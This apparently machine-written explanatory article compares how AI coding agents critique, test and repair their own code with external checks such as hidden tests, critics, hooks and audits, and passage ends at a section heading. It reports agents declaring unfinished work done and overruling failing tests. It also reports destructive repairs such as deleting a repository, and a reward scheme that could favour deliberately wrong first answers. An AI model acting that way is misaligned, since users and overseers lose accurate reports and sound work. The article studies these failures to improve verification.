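# Self-correction by AI coding agents compared with external verification

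## How coding agents work and what it means to check their work

An AI coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands in a loop until it declares a programming task done. The model only produces text, so software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions on a computer and feeds the results back. Programmers use coding agents to fix bugs, add features and upgrade old code. The agents check much of this work themselves by rereading it, running it and writing tests for it, and then report that it works. How much to trust the report depends on what the agent checked and whether anyone else checked the work.

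### One task, from request to "done"

Here is an invented illustration. A user has a log file in which each line records an event on a server. Many lines contain a date and an IP address, the number that identifies a computer on a network. The user asks an agent for a pattern that extracts the date from every line with an IP address. (A pattern, or regular expression, is a compact formula for the strings of text that a program should match.)

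Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, described what happens next in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the steps carry over to this case. The harness assembles a prompt out of standing instructions, a list of tools, a description of the working directory and the user's request. The model answers with either a final message or a request to use a tool. Suppose it requests the first ten lines of the log. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. All ten lines happen to look like this one:

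`10.0.0.7 2026-03-14 login ok`

The model now requests an edit that saves a pattern matching an IP address followed later on the same line by a date. It then requests a command that tests the pattern on six lines the model wrote itself, all with the IP address first. The command returns six dates. The model's next response contains no tool request, only a message that the pattern is saved and all tests pass, so the loop ends. The pattern misses all the lines further down the log in which the date comes first, such as `2026-03-14 login from 10.0.0.7`.

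As Bolin describes it, the agent's loop runs until the model stops requesting tools and writes to the user instead. This stopping rule doesn't check the message against the files, and agents sometimes report that the work is done when it isn't.

The illustration simplifies regex-log, a real task from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line jobs. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) prints extracts from a run in which the model MiniMax-M2.5 made the same assumption about word order. The model's pattern passed all 39 of the agent's final tests but failed the benchmark's grader.

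The model decides which lines to read, what to write, what to test, how to interpret the results and when to stop. The harness controls which tools exist, which commands need the user's permission and what text the model sees. Anthropic's *Agent loop* adds cost limits to that list. Permissions are a kind of check, but they guard against harmful commands and would not stop the agent from saving a faulty pattern. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the agent's work into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, and by default one model does all three.

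A harness can also have something other than the working model decide when to stop. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, Claude Code normally stops when the model judges that it has finished or needs more information. With the command `/goal`, the user writes down a condition, and a separate evaluator model tests that condition each time the agent tries to stop. The agent keeps working until it meets the condition or runs out of turns. The wording of the condition matters, because the faulty pattern would immediately satisfy "all tests pass" but not "finds a date on every line of the log that has both a date and an IP address".

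Zhang and colleagues distinguish four points at which a harness can prompt for checking: in the opening instructions, in reminders during the work, when the agent tries to finish, and just before the harness accepts the result. The agent checks its own work at the first three points, and a separate model checks it at the last. Without prompting, agents in these experiments did little checking as they worked. Only 6.2 to 13.6% of the turns in which an agent edited something were followed by a recognisable checking command before its next edit or the end of the run.

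### What a passing test is worth

A test is a short program that runs code on a chosen input and compares the output with an expected one. The agent can read and run visible tests, and revise its code until they pass. The six log lines are the weakest kind of visible test, because the agent wrote them after choosing the pattern. Hidden tests, which the agent can't see or change, determine whether the work is correct.

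SWE-bench is the best-known benchmark built this way. It consists of resolved bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects, along with the human developers' fixes. An agent receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two sets of tests, all of which the agent's code must then pass. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The second set, the regression tests, passes on the old code and should still pass after the agent's changes, which catches damage to unrelated features. For the log pattern, a single hidden test line with the date in front would expose the fault.

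A patch (a proposed change to code) can pass hidden tests and still be wrong. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) call a patch "plausible" if it passes a given set of tests and "correct" only if it meets the actual requirement. Passing tests shows that a patch is correct only if the tests cover the right behaviour, their expected outputs are valid, and the environment runs everything faithfully.

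The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra gave the classic statement of this gap in *Structured programming*. He argued that testing can reveal bugs but can never establish that there are none, because the possible inputs are far too numerous to test them all. For the log pattern, IP addresses in the common four-number format and the dates of a single century make about 157 trillion pairs, which would take about five years to test at a million a second. Even then, the faulty pattern would pass every test if each line put the IP address first.

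However, a programmer can prove a function correct by trying every input if the number of inputs is finite, as Hillel Wayne notes in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*. Today's log is finite, so the user could run the pattern on each line, but he would still need to know the right date for each one. Tomorrow's log might also contain lines that this test didn't cover.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, measured how often the gap matters in practice by writing stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that engineers had screened for quality. They ran the new tests on 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents. All the patches had passed the original tests, but 2,184 (19.8%) failed the new ones. One example closely resembles the log pattern. A task in Django, a toolkit for building websites, required code to hand a database password to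 another program, which accepts only text. The original test used the password "secret", which is already text, so it missed the error in 25 patches that never converted the password to text. These patches would break on a password stored as a number.

A check can accept wrong work, which is a false pass, or reject correct work, which is a false alarm. OpenAI had experienced engineers review 138 of the 500 Verified tasks and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of those reviewed. One of OpenAI's models had often failed these 138 tasks, so the figure doesn't carry over to the whole benchmark. In one task, the hidden tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. The stronger tests by Yu and colleagues had the same weakness at first. Wu and colleagues report that inspection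 found 53 tasks whose new tests were tied to details of the human developers' fix, and that the makers revised or removed these before the main evaluation.

### Self-correction, self-grading and checks from outside

Self-correction means a model revises its own output after feedback that it produced or gathered itself. Self-grading means the model judges whether its own work is correct, safe or complete. The agent in the illustration graded its own work but corrected nothing, because none of its tests failed.

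Researchers have used "self-correction" to mean different things. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes types of self-correction mainly by the source of the feedback, and calls it intrinsic when the model reconsiders its answer without outside input. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) keeps that category and contrasts it with self-correction that uses feedback from external information, including the output of tools that execute code. *A Survey on the Feedback Mechanism of LLM-based AI Agents* (2025) also classifies tools under external feedback.

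Under both schemes, the six log tests count as external because a real interpreter ran them, and it accurately reported what the pattern matched. But the agent chose the lines and wrote the expected dates, so the run could only confirm what the agent already assumed. In a stricter sense, external verification requires a verdict from evidence or a judge that the agent being checked neither created nor controls, so an agent running its own tests does not qualify.

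A critic is a separate model call that reviews the agent's work and returns findings. It often starts in a fresh context, meaning a new session without the conversation that produced the work. Every message and result in the agent's loop goes into its next prompt, so an agent that rereads its own work also sees its earlier reasoning. Anthropic recommends a reviewer with fresh context as less biased, though *Loop engineering* offers no measurements. A critic counts as external verification if the harness starts it and the agent can't change its instructions, but not if the agent starts it and chooses what it tests, such as a few lines beginning with an IP address.

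An independent audit goes further, because the auditor chooses the evidence and the criteria and reports to someone other than the producer. Engineers called this independent verification and validation (IV&V) long before coding agents existed. Virginia Tech's *Independent Verification & Validation (IV&V)* defines it as evaluation by a third party outside the development organisation, and the university requires it for complex information technology projects of very high risk. *Guiding Principles of IV&V*, a Malaysian government guide from Jabatan Digital Negara, explains that the engineering standard IEEE 1012 requires managerial, technical and financial independence. NASA justifies IV&V by citing the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station, where problems surfaced well into operation even though the agency's best engineers had worked on both. Most critics in coding harnesses are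 not independent auditors, because they report to the agent whose work they review.

### Finding, repairing and certifying

When people say that an agent "checked" its work, they may mean any of three acts: finding an error, repairing it, or certifying that none remains. Another of the recorded regex-log runs shows the difference between them. MiniMax-M2.5 had again declared success. This time a critic found the error by writing a single line, "logged 2024-05-20 from 192.168.1.1", and running the saved pattern on it, which returned nothing.

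The repair took longer. The agent accepted the finding and rewrote the pattern, but the new version still returned nothing on that same line. The agent needed roughly ten more turns of debugging to save a version that passed the grader. A repair can also spoil work that was sound. On a different task, setting up a server that publishes a website from a code repository, an instruction to verify led Qwen3.7-Max to delete the repository to prepare for another test. This removed the publishing script, the agent didn't fully rebuild what it had deleted, and the run failed. A run without the instruction passed. Two measures separate these effects. The fix rate is the share of wrong work that a review pass makes right, and the break rate is the share of right work that it makes wrong.

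Certifying is the hardest of the three because it is a claim about every input, including those nobody tried. A search that finds no error supports the claim only for the inputs it covered. Wu and colleagues give the example of DiffTGen, an older tool that generates inputs to expose faulty patches. It found such inputs for 39 of 79 suspect patches, which left the correctness of the other 40 undecided.

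### Questions to ask of any check

Wu and colleagues want evaluators to record five things about every verdict: where the tests came from and who saw them, which behaviour they cover, where the expected outputs come from, whether the tests ran, and how reviewers settled doubtful cases. Zhang and colleagues add a sixth, how findings lead to revision. The left-hand column of the table condenses these into questions for someone deciding whether to trust an agent's work, and the other columns answer them for four possible checks on the log pattern.

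| | The agent's own tests | Critic started by the harness | Hidden tests | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives the verdict? | The agent | A separate model call | A grading script | An outside engineer |
| On what evidence? | Six lines, all with the IP address first | Lines that the critic makes up | Lines stored in advance | Whatever the engineer selects, perhaps a month of real logs |
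| Against whose criterion? | The agent's reading of the request | The critic's reading of the request | The test writer's expected dates | The auditor's, drawn from what the log's users need |
| Who can alter the check? | The agent | Whoever configures the harness | The test writer | The auditor |
| What follows from a failure? | Whatever the agent decides | Findings go to the agent, which tries again | The work counts as failed | A report to someone who can refuse the work |

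The same patch can be acceptable by one criterion and unacceptable by another. The research group METR asked open-source maintainers whether they would accept agent-written patches that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half, even after METR adjusted for noise in their decisions (*Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, 2026). METR does not read the result as a fixed limit on what agents can do, because the agents, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to comments.

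It is easy to overlook who can change a check. In the MiniMax run that failed the grader, one of the agent's 33 tests failed partway through. The agent concluded that the test's expectation was wrong and changed it. It was probably right, because the test treated a space before the IP address as a fault, and the task ruled out only letters and digits there. But an agent that can overrule a failing test can do so for bad reasons as easily as for good ones, and the final score of 39 out of 39 would look the same either way.

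Sending a failure back to the agent also has a drawback. Wu and colleagues point out that once a model has used a test result to revise its code, that test no longer counts as unseen evidence. After the critic shows the agent a line with the date in front, success on that line shows only that the agent fixed the failure it was shown. Checking whether the new pattern handles the rest of the log requires lines the agent has not seen.

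## Methods by which an agent critiques, tests and repairs its own code

A coding agent can check and correct its own work by rereading and rewriting it, writing notes on a failed attempt before trying again, running the code and repairing what breaks, or producing many versions and using tests to choose one. Researchers published the best-known version of each method in 2022 and 2023, using models that are now several generations old, so the gains they reported are of historical interest. Today's harnesses still prompt agents to reread, run and repair their code. The methods differ most in where the feedback comes from. Sometimes the model produces all of it, and sometimes it comes from a benchmark's answer key, which an agent working for a user doesn't have.

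### Critique and rewrite: Self-Refine

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, gave one model three jobs, each with its own prompt. The model writes a draft, writes feedback on the draft, and then writes a new draft that takes the feedback into account. In pseudocode:

```
draft = model("Do this task", request)
history = [draft]
repeat at most 4 times:
    feedback = model("What should change?", request, draft)
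    if feedback contains the stop signal:
        return draft
    add feedback to history
    draft = model("Rewrite the draft", request, history)
    add draft to history
return draft
```

The prompts include worked examples of useful feedback, which points to a specific part of the draft and proposes a concrete change. In one example, the draft adds the numbers from 1 to n in a loop. The feedback is that the loop is slow and that the formula n(n+1)/2 gives the same sum, and the next draft is a single line that uses the formula. The model also sees its earlier drafts and feedback each time it rewrites, so that it doesn't repeat mistakes.

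Self-Refine is a pure case of intrinsic self-correction because its loop never runs the code, and the model judges the draft by its own reading of the request. The loop ends when the model's feedback contains the stop signal or after four rounds.

Self-Refine (Madaan et al., 2023) had models critique and revise their own drafts on seven tasks, two of which involved improving code, and reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points. GPT-4 sped up 27.3% of programs on its first draft and 36.0% after refinement. Its score for making code more readable rose from 27.4 to 56.2, though GPT-4 helped grade that task by counting suitably named variables. The content of the feedback made some difference. ChatGPT sped up 27.5% of programs with specific feedback, 26.0% with generic advice such as "Improve the efficiency of the code", and 24.8% when it rewrote its drafts without feedback.

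The method barely improved accuracy on maths problems. GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1%, and GPT-3.5 did not improve. Madaan and colleagues traced this to the feedback step, because ChatGPT responded "everything looks good" on 94% of the problems. Only about 75% of ChatGPT's first answers were right, so it must have approved at least three out of four of its wrong answers. The gain grew to more than five points when an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong, which suggests that the model could repair some of the mistakes it rarely found by rereading.

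For the log pattern, the feedback would probably concern faults visible in the pattern itself. A loose pattern accepts 999.1.1.1, even though no number in an IP address can exceed 255, so the model might tighten that part. It could also realise that a date may come before the IP address, but it would have to question an assumption it had just made, without seeing in the loop a log line that breaks it.

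### Notes carried to the next attempt: Reflexion

An agent that fails a task and starts again from nothing may fail in the same way. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) had the agent write itself a note after each failed attempt. An actor (the model that does the work) attempts the task, and an evaluator scores the attempt. If it fails, another model call uses the record of the attempt to write a note on what went wrong and what to do differently. The actor reads this note before it tries again. The memory holds only the last one to three notes, so that the prompt doesn't grow too long.

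One example comes from AlfWorld, a simulated household that the agent explores by typing commands. The agent has to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It finds the mug on desk 1, next to a lamp, but carries the mug to desk 2, where it tries and fails to use the lamp. The agent writes in its note that the lamp is on desk 1 and that it should go there first. The second attempt succeeds in three commands.

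The evaluator differed by task, so the gains mean different things. On HotPotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, the evaluator compared each answer with the answer key. The agent therefore knew for certain which answers were wrong and retried only those. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points, but an agent working for a user would have no such key. In AlfWorld, the best results came from a simple rule that Shinn and colleagues wrote by hand. If the agent kept repeating an action and getting the same response, or took more than 30 actions, it had to write a note and start over. With this rule, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks, a success rate 22 percentage points higher than without the notes.

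For programming, the agent wrote its own tests. The procedure was roughly this:

```
tests = model("Write tests for this task", request)
tests = up to 6 of the tests that are valid code
code  = model("Write the program", request)
repeat until the attempts run out:
    results = run(code, tests)
    if every test passes:
        return code
    note = model("What went wrong? What should change?", code, results)
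    code = model("Try again", request, code, results, note)
return code
```

In Reflexion, the interpreter checks whether the code passes each test, but the model wrote the expected outputs. In the paper's best-known result, GPT-4 solved 80% of HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems, by itself and 91% with Reflexion, without seeing the benchmark's hidden tests.

On MBPP, another benchmark of short Python problems, accuracy fell from 80.1% to 77.1%. Shinn and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of the agent's tests. Of the programs that passed all of these tests, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval and 16.3% on MBPP. Many programs that failed the tests were correct (40% on HumanEval and 59% on MBPP). Shinn and colleagues preferred these false alarms to false passes because a false pass ends the loop at once, whereas an agent that looks into a false alarm may notice that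 the test is at fault and leave the code alone.

Reflexion also removed parts of its method to see which ones mattered, using 50 hard HumanEval problems translated into Rust. GPT-4 solved 60% by itself and 68% with the full method. With tests but no notes, it stayed at 60%. With notes but no tests, it dropped to 52%, because the agent couldn't tell when its program was already right and went on to damage it. Each eight-point gap is four problems, so the experiment is suggestive at best. The weaker model starchat-beta solved 26% of HumanEval both with and without Reflexion.

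On the log task, Reflexion would probably stop after the first attempt. The agent wrote six lines, which happens to be the maximum number of tests Reflexion allows, and all six start with the IP address. The faulty pattern passes them, so the agent would never write a note.

### Repair from execution results: Self-Debug and CRITIC

Programmers sometimes find a bug by explaining their code line by line to a rubber duck. *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) applies this technique to language models. The model writes a program, the software around it runs the program, and the model explains in plain language what the program does. The model then compares the explanation and the results with the task and decides whether the program is correct. The loop ends when the feedback is that the program is correct, or after ten rounds. Most successful repairs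 took no more than three rounds.

In the worked example that teaches the model this procedure, the task is to write a database query that finds customers with both an "On Road" order and a "Shipped" order. The first query selects customers with either status, and explaining it reveals the mistake. The second looks for a single order with both statuses and returns an empty table, because an order has only one status. The third lists the customers for each status and keeps the names that appear on both lists.

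Self-Debug can also use tests. How much help the model got depended on the benchmark, as GPT-4's results show:

| Benchmark | Evidence from running the code | First program | After Self-Debug | Without running the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider (questions to database queries) | The first rows of the query's output, no tests | 73.2% | 73.6% | There were no tests |
| TransCoder (C++ to Python) | All ten of the benchmark's tests | 77.3% | 90.4% | 78.4% |
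| MBPP (short Python problems) | One of the benchmark's three tests | 72.8% | 80.6% | 76.4% |

On Spider, the model had to judge its own queries. An older OpenAI model, code-davinci-002, did better there than GPT-4, improving from 81.3% to 84.1%. On TransCoder, the model did not have to judge its programs, because the loop ran only for those that had failed a test. The model was repairing its programs using the same ten tests that determined its score.

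Shinn and colleagues object that Self-Debug uses the benchmark's true tests, so its results don't qualify for the usual measure of how often a single submission is right. The objection is strongest for TransCoder. On MBPP, two of the three tests were hidden and the visible one was also in the prompt for the first program, so the gain of 7.8 points is closer to what a user who supplies one example could expect. The last column of the table shows how much the gains depended on running the tests. Without running them, GPT-4 gained only about one point on TransCoder, and Chen and colleagues describe it as overconfident in its first programs.

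Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *CRITIC*, extended the idea to other tools. The model first uses a tool to check its answer, then writes a critique based on what the tool returned, and then corrects the answer. The researchers chose one tool for each kind of task:

- For factual questions, the model wrote queries for a Google search and read a short extract from the top result. It could correct its answer up to three times.
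- For maths problems, the model wrote a small Python program and saw the interpreter's error message or the computed answer. It could make up to four corrections, and stopped early if the result stayed the same for two revisions in a row.
- For offensive text, a scoring service called Perspective rated the text for insults, profanity and similar faults. The model rewrote the text until its score fell below 10%, for at most four rounds.

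These tools differ greatly in what they can establish. A search result may contain the right answer, whereas the Python interpreter can only report what a program does, for example that it uses an undefined variable. If the program runs but computes the wrong number, the model has to detect the error itself. The Perspective score was both the feedback and the final measure of success, so the model was again working directly to improve the quantity that the researchers measured. With this score as feedback, ChatGPT's probability of producing toxic text fell from 19.2% to 4.0%. It rose from 19.2% to 22.3% when the model had to rate its own text instead.

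Gou and colleagues conclude that outside feedback is crucial. Their results on factual questions and offensive text support this, but their maths results are less clear. ChatGPT gained an average of 7.0 points over three sets of maths problems with the interpreter, and still gained 5.5 points when the researchers withheld the interpreter's output. The older model text-davinci-003 lost 3.3 points on one of the three sets with or without the interpreter. The largest gains came when the model corrected only wrong answers. On GSM8k, a set of arithmetic word problems, ChatGPT rose from 72.5% to 78.2% when it could revise every answer, and to 83.9% when the researchers used an answer key to pick out the wrong ones. As with HotPotQA, a user's agent would not have that key.

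For the log pattern, running the code would immediately expose a missing bracket or a misspelled function name. Self-Debug might also expose the faulty pattern by having the model explain it. A plain explanation is "an IP address, then a date later on the same line", and an attentive model could notice that the user's request doesn't include the word "then". But if the first ten lines of the log were still in context, the model could easily take the explanation and the request to mean the same thing. The test run wouldn't reveal the error either, because it would have returned six dates for six lines. CRITIC's rule for maths programs would stop the loop once two revisions had produced those same six dates, although the repetition shows only that the output is stable.

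Neither method requires the agent to run the pattern on the whole log, where it would return nothing on many lines.

### Choosing among candidates: CodeT

A model that writes 100 programs for the same problem will often get some of them right, but it is hard to know which. *CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) had the same model write both the programs and the tests, and then looked for agreement between them.

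The procedure runs every program on every test and puts programs that pass exactly the same tests into one group. Each group gets a score, which is the number of programs in the group multiplied by the number of tests they pass:

*score = programs in the group × tests that they all pass*

CodeT then submits any program from the group with the highest score. In the paper's example, the task is to return the square of a number. Two programs pass the same three tests, so their group scores 2 × 3 = 6. Another program passes four tests but is alone in its group, which scores 1 × 4 = 4.

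The rule assumes that the model produces programs and tests independently of each other. It also assumes that wrong programs tend to be wrong in different ways, so two of them rarely pass exactly the same tests by chance. If both assumptions hold, a large group of programs that all pass the same large set of tests is probably correct.

The rule can select correct programs when a count of passed tests would select incorrect ones. One HumanEval problem asks whether all numbers in a list are below a threshold. A group of 30 programs mishandled numbers equal to the threshold, yet passed 226 tests. The correct group passed only 218 tests but had 61 programs. Multiplying the number of programs by the number of tests passed gives the correct group a score of 13,298, compared with 6,780 for the incorrect group.

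With code-davinci-002, a program picked at random from the 100 candidates was correct for 47.0% of HumanEval problems, while CodeT's choice was correct for 65.8%. On MBPP, the figures were 58.1% and 67.7%. All the feedback came from tests the model wrote itself, up to 500 per problem, though ten tests were enough for about half of the gain on HumanEval. At least one of the 100 candidates was correct for 92.1% of HumanEval problems, so CodeT chose a wrong program for many problems where a correct one was available. CodeT doesn't repair programs, so if all the candidates are wrong, it submits a wrong one.

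The second assumption fails when many candidate programs are based on the same misreading of the problem. In another HumanEval problem, the program must sort a list in ascending or descending order, depending on whether the sum of the first and last values is odd or even. Four programs added up every value in the list instead and passed 138 tests, for a score of 552. Three programs correctly added only the first and last values and passed 158 tests, but their score was 474, so the incorrect group ranked higher.

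With a weaker model, code-cushman-001, CodeT passed over a correct candidate on 53 of the 164 HumanEval problems. Chen and colleagues examined these cases by hand and attributed about 80% of them to the model's failure to understand the problem description. Tests from a stronger model improved the results. The small model InCoder solved 34.4% of MBPP problems when CodeT chose among its programs using InCoder's own tests, and 50.3% when CodeT used tests from code-davinci-002.

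The log pattern would be a hard case for CodeT. Suppose that 80 of 100 candidate patterns require the IP address to come first, 20 accept either order, and 90 of the model's 100 tests have the IP address first. The faulty patterns would score 80 × 90 = 7,200, while the correct ones, which pass every test, would score only 20 × 100 = 2,000. With these tests, CodeT would choose a correct pattern only if at least 48 of the 100 were correct.

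Researchers still use CodeT as a baseline. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) includes it with up to 500 tests per problem on an extended version of HumanEval. The limit drops to 100 on LiveCodeBench, which has longer problems and solutions, because generating tests there takes much more compute.

### Checks that the harness demands and the agent carries out

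In the methods above, a fixed program controls when the model critiques, tests or rewrites. A coding agent decides for itself, unless its harness prompts it to check. Zhang and colleagues give the exact wording and timing of the prompts in their experiments, which shows how simple such prompting is to set up.

A standing instruction is a paragraph in the opening prompt. One such instruction requires the agent to run what it changed the way people will really use it, read the output and fix whatever is wrong. It includes the warning "Re-reading the code and not spotting anything isn't evidence." The harness does nothing further, so the agent can forget the instruction or follow it badly.

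The harness can remind the agent to run what it has edited, or to describe the work as "unverified" if it can't. The reminder arrives after the agent has seen the results of its last tool requests and before its next turn. In one version the harness sends it after each edit, and in another after every third turn once the agent has begun editing. Both stop after four reminders.

The agent still chooses which checks to run. In one recorded run of a typesetting task that involved substituting words, Kimi-K2.7-Code checked that the document compiled but overlooked that some of its substitutions were not allowed. On a task to speed up a database query, DeepSeek V4-Flash confirmed that the output was unchanged but missed the requirement on running time.

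When the agent tries to finish, a harness with a completion gate sends it a message and continues the loop. The gates that Zhang and colleagues tested send one message, then accept the agent's next attempt to stop, whatever it has done in between. Some versions also intervene once 80% of the time limit has passed, so that a slow agent has time left for repairs.

The wording of the gates ranges from mild to blunt. The mildest is a request to reread the changes, much as in Self-Refine, while others are requests to run the work and read the output. The bluntest reads "An automated verification pass has determined this task is NOT complete," although no such pass has taken place. The agent's attempt to stop triggers this message whether or not the work is correct, so it contains no information about the work and only pushes the agent to search for a fault.

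This rejection sometimes leads an agent to fix its code. On regex-log, the benchmark task behind the log illustration, MiniMax-M2.5 rechecked its pattern after the rejection and found that it missed dates placed before the IP address. It removed the assumption about order and passed the grader. A gate can also lead an agent to spoil its work. When asked to recheck its work on a task to set up a publishing server, Kimi-K2.7-Code published test content, left it in place and failed, while a run without the gate passed. Across seven models, the average gains from reminders and gates were mostly modest and differed widely between models.

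Users of Claude Code and Codex can build such prompts with hooks, which are commands that the harness runs at fixed points in a session. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* describes a type of hook that runs after each successful tool request. Its example runs a linter, a program that scans code for likely mistakes, whenever Claude writes or edits a file. OpenAI's *Hooks* describes the same type for Codex and adds that such a hook can't undo what the tool has already done. Users can also supply standing instructions at the start of a session, either in a file named `CLAUDE.md` that Claude Code loads or through a Codex hook that adds text to the model's context.

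Completion gates use the "Stop" hook, which runs when the agent finishes responding. To reopen the work, the hook returns a short message such as this one for the log pattern:

```
{"decision": "block",
 "reason": "Run the pattern on every line of the log before you finish."}
```

The agent then continues working instead of stopping. *Codex CLI Hooks After GA* (2026) explains this behavior for Codex, and claudefa.st, a website about Claude Code, explains it for Anthropic's agent. A hook that always returned this message would keep the agent working forever, so both harnesses pass the hook a value that shows whether it has already reopened the work. Anthropic advises users to check this value. A simple gate can use it to send the agent back to work once and then let it finish, as in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues.

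Who judges the work depends on what the user puts in the hook. The message above leaves the judgement to the agent, which could run the pattern on the whole log, see thousands of dates and wrongly conclude that the pattern works. A script could instead count the lines that contain both an IP address and a date, compare that number with the number of dates the pattern returned, and block the agent until the two match. This would catch the faulty pattern, and it would be external verification provided that the user wrote the script and the agent couldn't change it. In Claude Code, a hook can also pass the decision to a Claude model, for conditions that a fixed rule can't capture. Codex currently runs only script hooks and skips other kinds.

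The proviso about changing the script matters because both harnesses can read hooks from files inside the project folder, where the agent edits. Codex requires the user to review and trust each hook's exact definition, and skips a hook whose definition has changed until the user reviews it again. Both harnesses also let an organisation's administrators install hooks that users can't turn off in their own settings.

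### The methods compared

In the table, "the agent's reading" means that the agent decides for itself what the request requires.

| Method | What it checks | Who judges | Source of the criterion | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | The text of the draft | The same model | The agent's reading, guided by worked examples | The model gives a stop signal, or after 4 rounds |
| Reflexion, for code | Results on up to 6 tests | The interpreter, by comparing outputs | Tests that the model wrote | All tests pass, or the attempts run out |
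| Self-Debug | The model's explanation of the code, and the results of running it | The benchmark's tests on TransCoder, the model elsewhere | The benchmark's visible tests, or the agent's reading | The feedback is "correct", or after 10 rounds |
| CRITIC, for maths programs | Error messages and the computed answer | The same model | The agent's reading | The result stays the same for 2 revisions, or after 4 corrections |
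| CodeT | Agreement between many programs and many tests | A scoring formula | Tests that the model wrote | After one ranking, without repairs |
| Standing instruction | Whatever the agent decides to run | The agent | The agent's reading | The agent decides to finish |
| Reminder after edits | Recent changes | The agent | The agent's reading | The agent decides to finish, with at most 4 reminders |
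| Completion gate with a fixed message | The finished work | The agent | The agent's reading | The agent's next attempt to finish |
| Completion gate with a script | Whatever the script measures | The script | Whoever wrote the script | The script no longer blocks |

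## Training models to correct and grade themselves

The prompts and hooks described so far leave the model itself unchanged. Developers can also train a model to correct its work by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. One way is fine-tuning on examples, in which the model learns to imitate collected text. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own responses, a grader gives each a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The model learns to produce whatever the grader scores highly, so the source of the score matters a great deal.

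People could write the corrections for the model to imitate. This helps, according to Communications of the ACM's *Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, but it is slow and expensive. Researchers therefore tried to train models on corrections that the models themselves had written.

### Why imitating corrections tends to fail

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to correct its own answers. They gave the model competition problems from the MATH dataset, then told it to correct each solution if it contained an error. Before the training, accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second.

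The researchers first fine-tuned the model only on transcripts in which it had turned a wrong answer into a right one. Second attempts still did harm, lowering accuracy from 55.4% to 41.2%. The training data had no examples of when to leave an answer alone. Adding transcripts in which a right answer stayed right almost eliminated the harm, but second attempts then raised accuracy by only 0.4 points.

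They also tried pairing wrong answers with right answers to the same problem, as if the right answer were a correction of the wrong one. This produced a gain of 1.8 points. When they added pairs of right answers, the model changed so little on its second attempts that it didn't correct any wrong answers or make any right ones wrong.

Kumar and colleagues found two causes. First, the examples contain mistakes the model made before training, but the trained model makes different ones. As fine-tuning continued, the model became better at correcting the old mistakes and worse at correcting its own. Second, the model can learn to write the best first answer it can and then repeat it. Ordinary reinforcement learning solves the first problem because the model practises on its current mistakes. It doesn't prevent the repetition, because on the training problems a correct first answer gets the same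 reward as a corrected one.

### SCoRe: a bonus for improving

Their method, SCoRe, makes repetition less attractive in two stages. In the first, the reward depends only on the second answer, and a penalty keeps the first answer close to what the untrained model would have written. The model can't raise its score by perfecting the first answer, so it has to learn to improve on it. In the second stage, both answers earn 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and the second answer also earns a bonus:

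*bonus = α × (reward for the second answer − reward for the first answer)*

Here α is a positive number, ideally greater than 1. If α is 2, for example, the rewards are:

| First answer | Second answer | Reward for the first | Reward for the second, with bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

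Changing a right answer to a wrong one now carries a large penalty. However, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns more reward than two right answers, so a model could in principle gain by deliberately getting its first attempt wrong. There is little sign that this happened. With training, first-attempt accuracy on MATH rose from 52.6% to 60.0%, and the number of HumanEval problems solved on the first attempt fell by only two out of 164.

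On MATH, the second attempt now raised accuracy from 60.0% to 64.4%. The share of wrong answers it fixed rose from about 10% to 15%, while the share of right answers it broke fell from 30% to 2%, so the model had mainly learned to leave right answers alone. Removing the first stage cut the second attempt's gain from 4.4 points to 2.2, and removing the bonus instead cut it to 2.6.

The results on code were better. Gemini 1.0 Pro, an older model, was trained on MBPP and then tested on HumanEval without access to the tests. It solved 86 problems on the first attempt and 106 on the second, repairing 25 programs and breaking 5. Before this training, the model had gone from 88 to 93, and its accuracy fell slightly with Self-Refine, a prompting method.

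Another code result shows why the model has to practise on its own mistakes. A model fine-tuned on pairs of wrong and right programs did almost as well as one trained with SCoRe at repairing faulty programs written by a different model, PaLM 2 (59.8% against 60.6%). But on HumanEval, where the fine-tuned model had to repair its own programs, its second attempts were worse than its first.

SCoRe's reward came from outside the model, based on known answers in mathematics and the benchmark's tests in programming. After training, the model worked without them. A company can collect thousands of problems with known answers for training, but this helps the user with the log file only if the model also corrects itself on tasks without known answers.

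### Checking within a single response

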